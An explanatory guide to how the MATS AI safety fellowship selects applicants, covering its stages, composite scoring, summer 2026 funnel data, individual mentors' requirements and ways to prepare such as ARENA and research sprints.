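# What MATS Mentors Require of Applicants, and How to Prepare

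## How MATS admits fellows and where mentors' requirements enter

MATS is a research fellowship in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. It pairs people new to the field with established researchers, called mentors, for 10 to 12 weeks of full-time work, mostly in Berkeley or London. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* gives the program's full name as Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. Older pages call fellows "scholars" because the name was ML Alignment & Theory Scholars as recently as the call for summer 2025 (MATS, 2025). MATS reports 631 alumni and more than 100 mentors, some at companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind and others at small research groups. Fellows in the round starting in January 2027 receive $6,400 a month, a computing budget, housing, meals and travel, and can apply to stay for another 6 to 12 months.

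MATS says in its advice to applicants that it selects about 4 to 7% of them. People can now apply more often because MATS moved to three fellowships a year with the autumn 2026 round (MATS, 2026). According to MATS, applications for the next fellowship, which runs from 1 June to 20 August 2027, open on 17 December 2026.

MATS divides its research into broad areas called tracks, and its tracks into streams. A stream is the research agenda of one mentor or group of mentors, and some streams belong to two tracks, as MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* shows. The winter 2027 round had seven tracks: Empirical, Theory, Strategy and Forecasting, Policy and Governance, Systems Security, Biosecurity, and Founding and Field-Building. Empirical, in which fellows run machine-learning experiments on real models, is the largest.

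Each stream has its own page, and most of these pages list requirements under the heading "Fellows we are looking for". On the page for Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep untrusted AI systems under control, the list is three short lines between the mentors' biographies and a note on how fellows get their projects. Other streams have longer lists, split into essential and preferred items. Some mention PyTorch, the Python library in which most safety researchers build, train and inspect neural networks, or ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a four-to-five-week course in machine-learning engineering for safety research. ARENA's exercises are public, and ARENA scheduled its ninth run for October and November 2026. Some mentors use the course as a benchmark; according to MATS, the mentors of one Theory-track stream want engineering experience "at least at the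 level of a program like ARENA" from anyone doing the stream's empirical work.

### The latest round, step by step

The most recent completed application round, for the programme starting on 19 January 2027, began with a general application open from 18 August to 6 September 2026. Applicants picked one or more tracks, described their background, wrote two answers of about 200 to 600 words each and named two referees. They also took a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning, which MATS says requires no special preparation. Some tracks had up to three extra questions. MATS did not allow applicants to use a language model to write any part of the application, and warned that it might disqualify those who did.

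After passing the first stage, applicants to the Empirical track took one or two standardised assessments of technical implementation and research taste (judgement about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing). The coding assessment takes three to five hours. Only those who advanced from the assessments could apply to streams. Applicants to the other six tracks applied to streams directly.

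At that point each applicant chose streams, answered each stream's questions, and ranked the streams by preference. The answers are usually short, though a few streams call for a research proposal. Applicants can choose any number of streams, and MATS compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors.

Mentors then reviewed the applications to their own streams through October and into early November. Many mentors interview applicants or set a work test, and the format varies by stream. Each stream then ranked the applicants it would take. MATS combined those rankings with the applicants' rankings of streams in a final two-sided matching, so that an applicant wanted by several streams would still get only one offer.

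Mentors' requirements enter the process at two points. Applicants read them when deciding where to apply, and MATS encourages people to read the published stream pages before the general application. Mentors use the same criteria, or whatever judgement lies behind them, when they rank applicants. If an Empirical applicant does badly on the central assessments, the mentor will normally never see the application, even if the applicant meets every requirement on the stream's list. Empirical applicants also have to take the coding test even if the list doesn't mention one. On the other tracks, applicants only have to pass the general application before reaching a mentor, so the list has more influence on the outcome.

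### When each stream reviewed its own applicants

Until recently, fewer steps separated applicants from mentors. For the winter 2024–25 programme, MATS (2024) asked candidates to fill in a general form and then apply to a particular mentor, "who will independently review their application". The mentor's own questions and the candidate's earlier research counted most. MATS advised that one strong application might be worth more than several moderate ones, and used the same wording for summer 2025. For winter 2026, it required a common pre-application and at least one stream application. Mentors still judged applicants mainly on the form for their own stream, and MATS warned that evaluations were not standardised between streams.

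Applying widely took a lot of work. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, one applicant reports spending 31 hours on the whole process and having nine interviews in one week of May, which the applicant calls an unusual number.

Under that system, a mentor's requirement list described nearly everything an applicant was judged on. It was never binding, because the mentor who wrote it also made the decision and could ignore any requirement for a candidate who impressed in some other way. A mathematician who had never trained a neural network only had to persuade one mentor. Central review now assesses applicants on a common scale before they reach a mentor. A mentor can still waive a requirement on the stream's own list, but has no comparable power over the central assessment.

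Summer 2026 was the first round with a fully central review, after a partly central one in the previous round. In its call for that summer, MATS (2026) told applicants to expect a form that would take one to two hours, followed by evaluations that depended on their mentors and streams. Applications received a central score between these two stages.

### The summer 2026 funnel

The detail on that round comes from a web report of 10 May 2026, *MATS fellow selection — cross-part analysis*, and its sub-reports. The report names no author. It describes its material as anonymised MATS data from five cohorts, and its purpose as helping to design the autumn 2026 selection. A methods note cites a file called CLAUDE.md, the usual name for the instructions people give Anthropic's coding agent, so an AI agent probably did part of the work.

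The sub-report *How many applicants made it to each stage?* has the basic counts:

| Point in the process | People | Share of applicants | Share of previous row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | |
| Passed Stage 1 (first screen) | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached Stage 3 (stream review) | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Got a test, interview or ranking from a stream | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
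| Made at least one stream's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

The offer rate was 5.7%, within the 4 to 7% that MATS advertises. A language model carried out the first screen, which removed few people. Central scoring then removed 1,187, or about 60% of those left, and the streams passed over 615 of the remaining 804. Nearly two thirds of applicants were therefore out before stream review began, when no mentor's requirement list could have affected their result. Of the 126 offers, 107 went to people who had ticked the Empirical track, though applicants could tick several.

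The number of people at Stage 3 is less certain than the table suggests. The overview has "~600" advancing on their scores, the funnel has 804, and a third sub-report, *Stream–applicant matching*, has 1,059. The 600 looks like a rounded count for the Empirical track alone, where the funnel has 638. The gap between 804 and 1,059 probably comes from different counting methods. The funnel uses a database field for the furthest stage a person reached, while another part of the analysis counts everyone with a stream application on file, which also raises the Empirical figure from 638 to 791. If the 1,059 was counted the second way, that would explain the gap. The share of Stage 3 applicants who made a ranked list is 24% if the total is 804 and 18% if it is 1,059. The commentary under the funnel puts it at about 30%, which neither count supports.

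That is one of several places where the commentary doesn't match the tables. The tables are mostly consistent with one another, so they are more trustworthy than the commentary.

The matching seems to have worked reasonably well for applicants. Of the 108 people who accepted an offer, 66 joined one of their top three streams, including 40 who joined their first choice. Another 18 joined a stream that was not on their preference list, often because they had not submitted one.

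### The composite score

For the Empirical track, the central review in summer 2026 boiled each applicant down to one number. A language model graded the application materials against written rubrics, and MATS combined the grades with fixed weights, which *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* sets out:

Composite = 0.50 × (research skills × relevance) + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

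Technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × maths

Relevance is a multiplier for how closely the applicant's research experience fits the streams in question: 1.0 for a direct fit, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience. The scoring came before the main stream applications, so applicants' experience was presumably compared with the streams they had marked in the first form, although marking any was optional for most tracks.

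Suppose an applicant has good research experience in a neighbouring field. On a scale of 0 to 1, used here for simplicity (the real scores ran from 0 to 4), that experience gives her 0.8 for research skills with the adjacent multiplier. She gets 0.4 for machine-learning engineering, 0.7 for software engineering, 0.5 for maths and 0.7 for soft skills.

- Research: 0.50 × 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.34
- Technical execution: 0.50 × 0.4 + 0.30 × 0.7 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.51, and 0.35 × 0.51 = 0.1785
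- Soft skills: 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105
- Total: 0.6235

Suppose she spends some months on machine-learning engineering and raises that grade from 0.4 to 0.6. Her composite score goes up by 0.035, because machine-learning engineering is half of technical execution and 17.5% of the composite. Maths is 7%. If her existing research had counted as directly relevant, her score would have gone up by 0.06. To gain that much from engineering alone, she would have to raise her engineering grade to about 0.74.

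These weights are documented only for summer 2026. The winter 2027 round had different tracks and its own assessments of coding and research taste, and MATS may well combine the results differently.

*Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* measures how well the score predicted which applicants streams would rank. It uses AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen applicant who made a stream's ranked list has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Across all 1,683 Empirical applicants, the AUC was 0.82, but much of that is circular because the score itself determined who reached the streams, and people below the cut mostly had no chance of being ranked. Among the 791 who did apply to streams, the AUC was 0.68, so the ranked applicant had the higher score about two times in three. If mentors could see the score when they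 ranked, part of even that agreement may be due to the score's influence on them.

Streams ranked 29% of applicants in the top fifth by score, 8% in the next fifth and between 1 and 3% in each of the lower three. The table shows 16%, 30% and 31% of applicants in those lower three fifths reaching Stage 3, or roughly 260 people, although the commentary beside it says they "essentially never reach Stage 3". Some of them got there because MATS "topped up" the pool with at least 118 applicants outside the normal cut, and streams ranked 11% of that group. In all, about 22 of the 147 Empirical applicants on a ranked list had scores in the lower three fifths. Most applicants in the top fifth reached stream review but didn't make any stream's list.

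## What the lists ask for and whom the streams choose

After central scoring in summer 2026, streams still had several times more applicants than they could take. Mentors' lists describe how they mean to choose among them. The requirements cover engineering, mathematics, a research record, and general qualities such as clear thinking. Most describe a level of skill that an applicant can reach by any route, but a few are credentials, such as a first-author project.

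### Engineering

MATS says applicants to the Empirical track must above all be able to plan and run experiments on language models or other neural networks, and adjust quickly to the results. This usually requires solid Python skills, "with and without AI coding tools". MATS gives education and seniority less weight on this track than on others.

Individual mentors set the level more exactly. Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland run Timaeus, a non-profit that applies singular learning theory to AI safety. The theory relates how well a model generalises to the geometry of its best parameter settings. For summer 2026, according to MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland* page, they asked empirical applicants for at least the level of "a program like ARENA", so someone who learned the same material alone would meet the requirement. A person at that level can build and debug a small transformer (the type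 of network behind today's language models). Fellows at Timaeus need this because they measure how a model's parts and predictions respond to small changes in its data, which they can't do with a finished model available only through a chat window.

Gabriel Kulp asks less of applicants to his Systems Security stream, though its subject looks more forbidding. His fellows study side channels, which are leaks of information from a processor through its power use, radio emissions or sound. In one example, they would work out which of a model's sub-networks were active at each step and guess from that what text the model produced. The essential items on MATS's *Gabriel Kulp* page are having trained or fine-tuned a transformer in PyTorch, knowing basic electronics, and having written a research paper, "even as a class assignment". Kulp accepts toy models and work done by following a guide, so an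 applicant can meet the PyTorch item by having got a training run to work once. That is enough to start, because fellows run the model and read the sensors from the same notebook and mainly need to know which computation is happening when a reading changes. Experience with oscilloscopes, chip design or GPU programming is "nice to have".

MATS has since widened Kulp's stream to cover other data-centre hardware. Applicants should read the individual lists because a stream's requirements can differ from those of its track. In its October 2026 description of the Systems Security track, MATS asks for real depth in systems or security and treats machine-learning expertise as preferred. Kulp, however, required some machine learning but did not require hardware experience from applicants with other evidence of exceptional ability.

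### Mathematics

The Theory track has the most demanding mathematical requirements. MATS asks applicants to this track for fluency in formal reasoning and values "demonstrated ability to do hard formal work" more than their background. Ideally, they show this ability through written work that mentors can read.

Abram Demski's stream belongs to this track. He works on agent foundations, which tries to describe mathematically what it means for something to have beliefs and pursue goals, and studies when one agent can justifiably trust another. According to MATS's *Abram Demski* page, applicants must be able to read and write proofs and have some fluency with probability and with expected utility theory, in which an agent compares actions by the average value of their outcomes, weighted by probability. Demski prefers applicants who also know updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows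 the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation. He gives less weight to familiarity with logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

Demski adds that fit is "roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill". But he is flexible even about an essential requirement, since he thinks someone with great philosophical depth and almost no mathematics "could be an OK fit", though that person would probably struggle with proofs.

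Proof-based work of this kind is quite different from the mathematics in most interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. Interpretability researchers treat a model's internal state as a vector, a long list of numbers, and work with it mostly through linear algebra. *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), by Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, includes a typical exercise for beginners. The beginner averages a small model's internal states over 32 happy prompts, subtracts the average over 32 sad ones, and adds the difference back in while the model writes. If the text comes out happier, the method worked. The beginner has to understand what adding and averaging vectors means, and can check the result by running the code.

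The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley, works on problems that can't be solved by running code alone. ARC wants to estimate quantities such as a network's average output by reasoning from its weights, at least as well as one could by running the network on many random inputs. This is easy for a single neuron. Suppose it has two inputs, each an independent standard normal variable, with weights 3 and 4, and outputs the weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The sum has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the average output is exactly 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. By contrast, the error from sampling shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples. In a deeper network, the inputs to later neurons are no longer normal or independent, so the formula fails. The researcher then needs an approximation and a proof of how far off it can be, because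 tests on a few networks can't rule out a counterexample.

ARC describes the level it wants as "mathematical maturity", the ability to read, write and judge proofs in unfamiliar areas. Its list changed between MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* page for summer 2026 and MATS's page of the same name for autumn 2026:

| Item | Summer 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematical maturity, and a background at the level of a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university | Essential; mathematics only | Essential; mathematics, physics or computer science |
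| Productive research without a formal problem statement | Essential | Preferred |
| Good communication about technical topics | Not listed | Essential |
| Interest in ARC's higher-level agenda | Not listed | Essential |
| Possible interest in a full-time job at ARC by September 2027 | Essential | Essential |
| Willingness to work from ARC's Berkeley office | Preferred | Preferred |
| Background in machine-learning theory or theoretical computer science | Preferred, with theoretical physics as an alternative | Optional extra |
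| Basic machine-learning engineering | Preferred | Optional extra |

ARC widened its criteria to include physicists and computer scientists without lowering the level it expects. It also stopped treating the ability to work without a formal problem statement as essential, which helps strong mathematicians who have never had to define a problem themselves. Engineering became less important, probably because ARC now expects most of its projects to be mainly theoretical. ARC uses the university benchmark to describe a standard and doesn't require applicants to have attended such a university, though some may read it that way.

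George Robinson, formerly of ARC, ran a separate London stream in autumn 2026 with the same benchmark. Most of the list MATS published for his stream matches ARC's word for word, so the two lists reflect one group's standard and shouldn't count as evidence that theorists in general agree on it.

Another stream, in both the Theory and Empirical tracks, builds theories of deep learning from simplified models. Its mentors want a background in statistical physics or nonlinear dynamical systems. A pure mathematician who easily met ARC's requirements could lack this background but could learn it from a textbook, whereas mathematical maturity takes longer to acquire that way.

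### A research record

Maksym Andriushchenko, who leads an AI safety group at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, set one of the most demanding research requirements. For autumn 2026, according to MATS's *Maksym Andriushchenko* page, he wanted earlier research related to AI safety, with "at least one completed project with first-author contribution". The first author of a machine-learning paper is normally the person who did most of the work. He also listed a strong computer science background, familiarity with deep-learning frameworks, independence and clear communication. Software engineering was the only item he qualified with "ideally". The project has to be finished and about safety, but it doesn't have to be a publication, and coding practice can't replace it.

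Timaeus is stricter about the form of the evidence but accepts a wider range of subjects. Murfet and Hoogland look for publications "by default", so an applicant may be able to offer something else, and they accept research from outside machine learning. They want theoretical applicants to have research experience in a field such as mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science. Applicants don't need to know singular learning theory in advance, but those who pass the first round have to read up on it.

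"Research experience" can therefore mean anything from Kulp's class paper to Andriushchenko's first-author project. Some mentors let applicants substitute one strength for another. Paul Riechers and Adam Shai, who study how neural networks represent the world, want significant experience in either research or engineering, and give a PhD in any field as an example of significant research experience.

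### Open lists

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, has the most open list. His page for autumn 2026, MATS's *Richard Ngo*, begins "No required qualifications". He wants "very clear and curious thinking", and good blog posts or creative projects count as evidence of it. He adds that the best candidates probably have something interesting to say about his existing work. This is a high standard, and a course certificate doesn't help an applicant meet it.

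For the previous cohort, summer 2026, Ngo listed a similarly open-sounding criterion, clarity of reasoning, under "Fellows we are looking for". In the overview higher up the same page, he described the work as mainly suited to people with "strong mathematical backgrounds" who had read his writing on the subject. Anyone who skipped the overview would have missed the hardest requirement. Ngo dropped the mathematics requirement when he replaced a single theoretical project with a free choice of topic.

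A mentor's criteria can also become stricter. In MATS's listing for an earlier version of the Systems Security track, a technical governance mentor had "No hard requirements" and gave bonus points for research experience and knowledge of the field. By October 2026 the same mentor's stream had narrowed to verifying how AI developers use computing power, and its list included strong analytical and writing skills, good judgement and some knowledge of the AI landscape.

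Lee Sharkey of the interpretability company Goodfire has five criteria: science background, quantitative skills, engineering skills, interest in safety research, and conscientiousness. On MATS's *Lee Sharkey* page he warns that "this is not a score sheet", and says that in the past he chose some people who were outstanding in one dimension and others who were good at everything, which worked well. He wants mathematics relevant to interpretability, possibly including advanced topics that the field hasn't used much yet. By conscientiousness he means the ability to bring a project to a completed-enough state, which is close to what Andriushchenko infers from a finished paper. MATS published the same five criteria for Sharkey's previous cohort, even though his technical agenda changed between the two, so applicants can fairly safely prepare for them in advance.

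Arthur Conmy, a researcher at Anthropic and a former MATS fellow, cares most about speed. For winter 2027, he calls fast execution "highly important" on MATS's *Arthur Conmy* page. He also values a good sense of what to do next, but he likes to be closely involved and finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to execute fast from scratch. He also interviews people from Nanda's research sprint whom Nanda doesn't take.

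Nanda divides the work in much the same way. In his call for applications, *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* (2025), he describes his main role as lending fellows his research taste while they do the daily coding and experiments. Taste takes years to acquire but little time to use, so a mentor can supply it in a weekly meeting. Mentors can't supply fast, competent coding that way, so they have good reason to insist that applicants can execute and to be patient about taste, though both are parts of research skill.

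### Whom the streams ranked

MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, a sub-report of the selection analysis, lets readers compare the lists with the choices streams made in summer 2026. It sorts 34 streams open to Empirical applicants into families by subject. One family works on interpretability. Another works on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether models could, for example, help make a weapon. A third works on AI control and oversight, or how to supervise models that people can't fully trust.

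For each of these families, the sub-report fits a logistic regression to estimate how an applicant's odds of making at least one ranked list in the family depend on five scores from the central review.

| | Interpretability | Capability evaluations | Control and oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Streams | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Applied to the family | 604 | 699 | 627 |
| Ranked | 41 (6.8%) | 60 (8.6%) | 59 (9.4%) |
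| Applicants in the regression | 325 | 335 | 325 |
| Research skills × relevance | +0.81 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Machine-learning engineering | +0.23 | +0.31 | +0.23 |
| Software engineering | +0.09 | +0.14 | +0.49 |
| Maths | +1.16 | −0.11 | +0.15 |
| Soft skills | +0.21 | −0.43 | +0.46 |

The last five rows are standardised coefficients. Each is the change in the logarithm of the odds when one score rises by a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary among the applicants in that regression) and the other four stay the same. Raising e to the coefficient gives the multiplier on the odds, which for maths in interpretability is e^1.16, or about 3.2. An interpretability applicant with a 6.8% chance of making a list has odds of 0.073. Scoring one standard deviation higher in maths raises those odds to 0.233, a chance of about 19%. The same increase in research skills raises the chance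 to about 14%. In control and oversight, where the starting chance is 9.4%, an increase of one standard deviation raises it to about 14.5% for software engineering and about 11% for maths.

The commentary in the sub-report describes control streams as weighting maths "strongly negative", but the sub-report's table contradicts this. MATS's overview of all the analyses mentions only software and soft skills for these streams, which is consistent with the table. Maths probably neither helped nor hurt applicants much there.

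The table has no margins of error, and the samples are small. Only about half of each family's applicants had all five scores, so the interpretability regression may include little more than 20 of the 41 people ranked. If so, a rough calculation gives each coefficient a standard error of about 0.2 or more. The maths and research coefficients for interpretability are still clearly distinguishable from zero. Those for software and soft skills in control are only just distinguishable, and most of the rest aren't. The families also overlap, because people could apply to streams in several of them and one stream counts in both interpretability and control.

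The choices of capability evaluations streams are the hardest to interpret. The five scores predict them poorly, with an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.75 for control and 0.84 for interpretability. The largest coefficient is the negative one for soft skills, but this is weak evidence that these mentors dislike good communicators. Overlapping scores can produce a negative coefficient by accident, and a language model's grade for soft skills may not measure what a mentor notices in an interview.

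The results for control and oversight fit the work. Researchers in this area build monitoring systems around AI agents, which takes a lot of ordinary software engineering, and in at least one monitoring stream on the Empirical track, all the fellows work on the same project. Writing reliable code and getting on with colleagues matter more there than on a solitary project.

The small role of engineering in interpretability is more surprising, because MATS treats it as the core of the whole Empirical track. But central scoring had already removed most weak engineers before the streams chose, so engineering could be essential and still do little to distinguish the applicants who remained. Research skills made up half of the composite score used in that filter, so the small research coefficients for the other two families don't show that those mentors ignore research. Maths made up only 7%, so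 applicants could reach the streams with very different levels of it, which gave interpretability mentors larger differences to consider when choosing.

Individual streams differ within a family too. MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares each stream's ranking of applicants with their ranking by composite score, and the overview reports that agreement varies widely. Where agreement is low, the mentor may have seen something the score doesn't measure, such as the speed of execution Conmy looks for, or may have ranked almost randomly. The data can't be used to distinguish these explanations. They also can't be used to test the lists of theorists such as Demski, whose streams aren't in the regressions, or of mentors who do Kulp's kind of security work, because the two security streams in the analysis ranked four people between them and only one of the four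 had complete scores.

Nanda's advice to beginners seems to contradict the importance of maths in interpretability. In *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, he starts the maths with linear algebra, at the level of understanding what a basis is and how to change it. He thinks people "wildly overestimate the actual core skills required". When he chooses fellows, he looks for clear writing, taste, technical skill, scepticism and pragmatism, and doesn't mention maths separately. In one cohort, five of his eight fellows arrived with minimal interpretability experience.

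Nanda's account and the regression can both be right. He is describing what someone needs to start doing useful research. The regression describes who came out ahead when eight streams ranked 41 people out of 604, most of whom presumably already knew basic linear algebra. Nanda's own choices aren't in the regression, because he runs a separate selection process. His research also needs less mathematics than some. MATS's *Neel Nanda* page, which leaves the space for requirements blank, describes a pragmatic approach that includes simply reading a model's written reasoning and editing it to see what changes. Sharkey tries to break a network's weights down into parts that each do something understandable, and a few streams with agendas like that could account for much of the maths coefficient. The maths score may also reflect research experience, since a physicist who has spent five years on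 a doctorate will usually have strong mathematics and a lot of practice at research.

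## What the requirements imply for preparation

MATS advises future applicants to get research experience, improve their engineering, practise coding problems if their track has a coding test, and publish what they find. For research experience, it suggests an independent project, a master's or PhD in AI safety, or a programme such as SPAR, in which beginners work part-time on a mentor's project. For engineering, it suggests bootcamps such as ARENA. All of this advice fits the mentors' lists, but the steps take anywhere from a weekend to several years, and MATS's admissions data support some of them much better than others.

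### ARENA

ARENA's in-person course starts with an optional week on training neural networks in PyTorch. Participants then build their own version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and learn to trace a behaviour to parts of the network. A week on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, covers the main methods for training chat models. In the evaluations week, participants write tests of model behaviour, build simple agents and learn the basics of AI control. They finish with a week-long project, often a replication of a published paper.

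For the October 2026 course, ARENA looked for people who could code well in Python and knew some linear algebra, calculus and probability. It also assigned about eight hours of preparatory work. Places are about as scarce as at MATS. According to ARENA, 571 people applied for the previous course, held in May and June 2026, and 27 started it. Of the 26 who finished, 12 had a doctorate or were working on one.

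Most people who use ARENA to prepare for MATS will therefore work through the public exercises alone. The 2026 participants guessed that learning the whole course unsupervised would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average. If those are 40-hour weeks, that is nearly nine months at ten hours a week. One participant valued the course mainly for its structure and motivation, not its speed. TARA offers some of that structure to people with jobs through a 14-week part-time course on ARENA's curriculum, held in cities across Asia and the Pacific. Nine of the 15 graduates it tracked from 2025 found a fellowship or safety role within a year, but that sample is too small to show how much the course helped.

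ARENA's participants rated their own PyTorch ability at 4.3 out of 10 before the course and 7.0 after it. These are self-ratings without a comparison group, but five weeks of daily PyTorch very likely taught them something. The career results are weaker evidence, because all six participants who had full-time safety jobs arranged by the end had their offers before the course began.

An applicant who finished the exercises probably has the engineering level Murfet and Hoogland ask for, at least when given instructions. But finishing them doesn't show whether the applicant can choose a question or notice that a result is wrong, and anyone can have a coding agent fill them in. The final project is better evidence, especially if the applicant went beyond the original paper and reports what failed.

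Nanda advises beginners in interpretability to spend at most a month, or about 200 working hours, on the basics, and recommends including ARENA's chapter on coding a transformer. They should then spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, before moving on to more ambitious sprints of one or two weeks. By default, they drop the project after each sprint and start another. He reasons that people learn fastest where feedback is fast. A beginner finds out within minutes whether an experiment runs, but may need months to find out whether it was a good choice of experiment.

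### Proof-based streams

ARENA is the wrong first step for someone aiming at a proof-based stream. It teaches how to build and test models but not how to write proofs, and Theory applicants don't take the Empirical track's coding assessment. Even when ARC listed machine-learning engineering as a preference, the example MATS gave was running experiments on small neural networks. A mathematician can learn to do that in a few weekends after preparing the mathematics.

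The recorded lectures by Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, are a better starting point because they come with homework. An applicant who writes out full solutions soon discovers which arguments she can't complete, which is easy to miss when only watching or reading. But someone else chose the homework questions and knows they can be answered. To show a mentor that she can do more than solve such questions, she needs to write up a small result of her own.

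### Nanda's research task

Nanda's admissions process is useful practice. In August 2025 he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, then send him a write-up with a short summary. General study beforehand didn't count towards the limit. About 32 people would enter a paid five-week online phase, with three part-time weeks of preparation and two full-time weeks of research in pairs. The eight or so with the best projects would go on to the 12-week fellowship.

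Nanda kept the same format for summer 2026, according to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025), a notice from MATS's operations staff. The deadline was 23 December, before most other streams had opened. Anyone hoping to join him in summer 2027 may want to look for his call now, because it could close early again.

Prior experience in the field is not essential. Five of the eight fellows in one cohort were nearly new to interpretability, and Nanda's four most recent cohorts as of August 2025 included seven undergraduates, five former software engineers and two quantitative traders, alongside nine current or recent machine-learning PhD students.

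The task also seems to pick up something that central scoring misses. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* follows 23 of Nanda's trainees who also went through the central review for summer 2026. Streams ranked five of the nine who passed that review and eight of the 14 who failed, almost the same proportion. MATS points out that the 14 had low composite scores, so they were not near misses. But Nanda ran his own selection, and the analysis doesn't separate his choices from other mentors' choices, so the result may partly show that he liked the people he had already picked.

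A 2024 account, from before MATS introduced central review, suggests that other mentors valued similar skills. The applicant, who spent 31 hours applying to MATS 6.0, had 12 interviews and received five offers, and found that brainstorming research ideas mattered more than memorising papers.

### What the admissions data support

Of the ways to prepare, coding practice has the most data behind it. For several rounds, MATS used CodeSignal, a timed, standardised coding test. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' scores on the test with admission and with mentors' later ratings of fellows' knowledge, research and commitment to the mission. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* also examines education, background and, for the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores.

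| Programme | CodeSignal and admission (AUC) | CodeSignal and mentor ratings (correlation) | Variation in ratings explained by all features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winter 2024–25 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 8% |
| Summer 2025 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 34% |
| Winter 2026 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 26% |

Good scores went with admission but not with better ratings afterwards. This doesn't show that coding is useless, because mentors only rate people who got in. Suppose a programme scores coding and research out of 10 and admits people whose scores add up to about 14. One fellow might have 5 for coding and 9 for research, and another the reverse. If the work depends equally on both skills, these fellows will do equally well, so coding will appear unrelated to performance even though either of them would do better with stronger coding. Admission also removes most weak coders, which leaves less variation in coding skill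 to study.

Among people who code well enough to get in, a higher test score is a poor guide to who will do better research. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that scores on the custom version of the test used in summer 2026 predicted being ranked with an AUC of only 0.61 and added almost nothing to the composite. Empirical applicants still have to pass the coding assessment, so a few timed practice sessions make sense, but months of puzzles don't.

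According to the commentary on mentor ratings, application features explain less than 25% of the variation in ratings, but the three figures in its own table are 34%, 26% and 8%. The commentary may be closer to the truth than the table. The analysis appears to use nine features for the later cohorts, and nine features of pure noise would explain about 14% of the variation among the 67 people in the summer 2025 regression. The standard correction for this lowers the three figures to about 23%, about 12% and zero.

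A rejection is weak evidence about how someone would do as a fellow. MATS encourages people to reapply and doesn't hold earlier applications against them. MATS found that returning applicants do better in the application process than newcomers, mostly because more of them get through the early stages. This may be partly because applicants improve and partly because those who came close are more likely to try again.

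Published work has better support than coding scores, though less than MATS suggests. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, reviewers' scores for publication record were the strongest predictor of whether fellows from the two latest cohorts published afterwards. That result covers 21 people in one cohort and 87 in the other, of whom only 13 had published, and people who have already published would be expected to publish again. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* says that publication record also predicts mentor ratings, but the analysis it cites finds no consistently strong feature and identifies research independence as the promising one.

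Applicants with references from AI safety organisations were also more successful. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 19.6% of applicants with such a reference and 7.2% of those without one. Applicants with these referees have often done safety research already, so the reference itself may not explain much of the gap. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that winter 2026 fellows with these references were rated 0.33 points higher on a ten-point scale, but the references added no predictive power beyond central reviewers' scores. In the same data, fellows with a referee from academic machine learning were rated 0.49 points lower. Few people would take that as a reason to avoid machine-learning professors as referees, so the smaller 0.33-point gap deserves at least as much caution.

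A supervised project is still a good use of time, because it can produce both research and a referee who has seen the applicant work. Collecting courses and memberships is a poor use of time. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found that the number of kinds of safety engagement applicants listed predicted whether they were ranked barely better than chance (AUC 0.525). It suggests asking people what they built, published or contributed instead.

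Research taste is harder to practise for, but it seems to count. In summer 2026 some streams set a test in which applicants assessed a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that streams ranked 47% of applicants who scored in the top band and 12% of those in the bottom band. Test scores had almost no correlation with the composite, so someone with a modest CV could do well. Small projects are probably the best practice, because they make a beginner decide repeatedly what to try next and when to give up.

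### PyTorch when an AI agent writes the code

Coding agents have changed what it means to be fluent in PyTorch. MATS wants applicants who can code in Python both with and without them. Nanda thinks researchers who don't make language models a core part of their coding are making a mistake, and he credits better models with much of the improvement he saw in his fellows over six months. He doesn't mind if beginners need a model's help to code a technique, as long as they can correctly explain how the technique works.

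The exercise of steering a model with happy and sad prompts shows why the explanation matters. A model's internal state at the first token of a prompt is often abnormally large, so Nanda tells learners to leave it out of their averages. If a coding agent includes it, the script still runs and produces a vector of the right length, but the vector may be distorted. The result also depends heavily on the strength of steering. If the agent tries only one value and the text doesn't get happier, a beginner who doesn't know this may conclude that the method failed. Fluency now depends more on catching such mistakes than on remembering function names.

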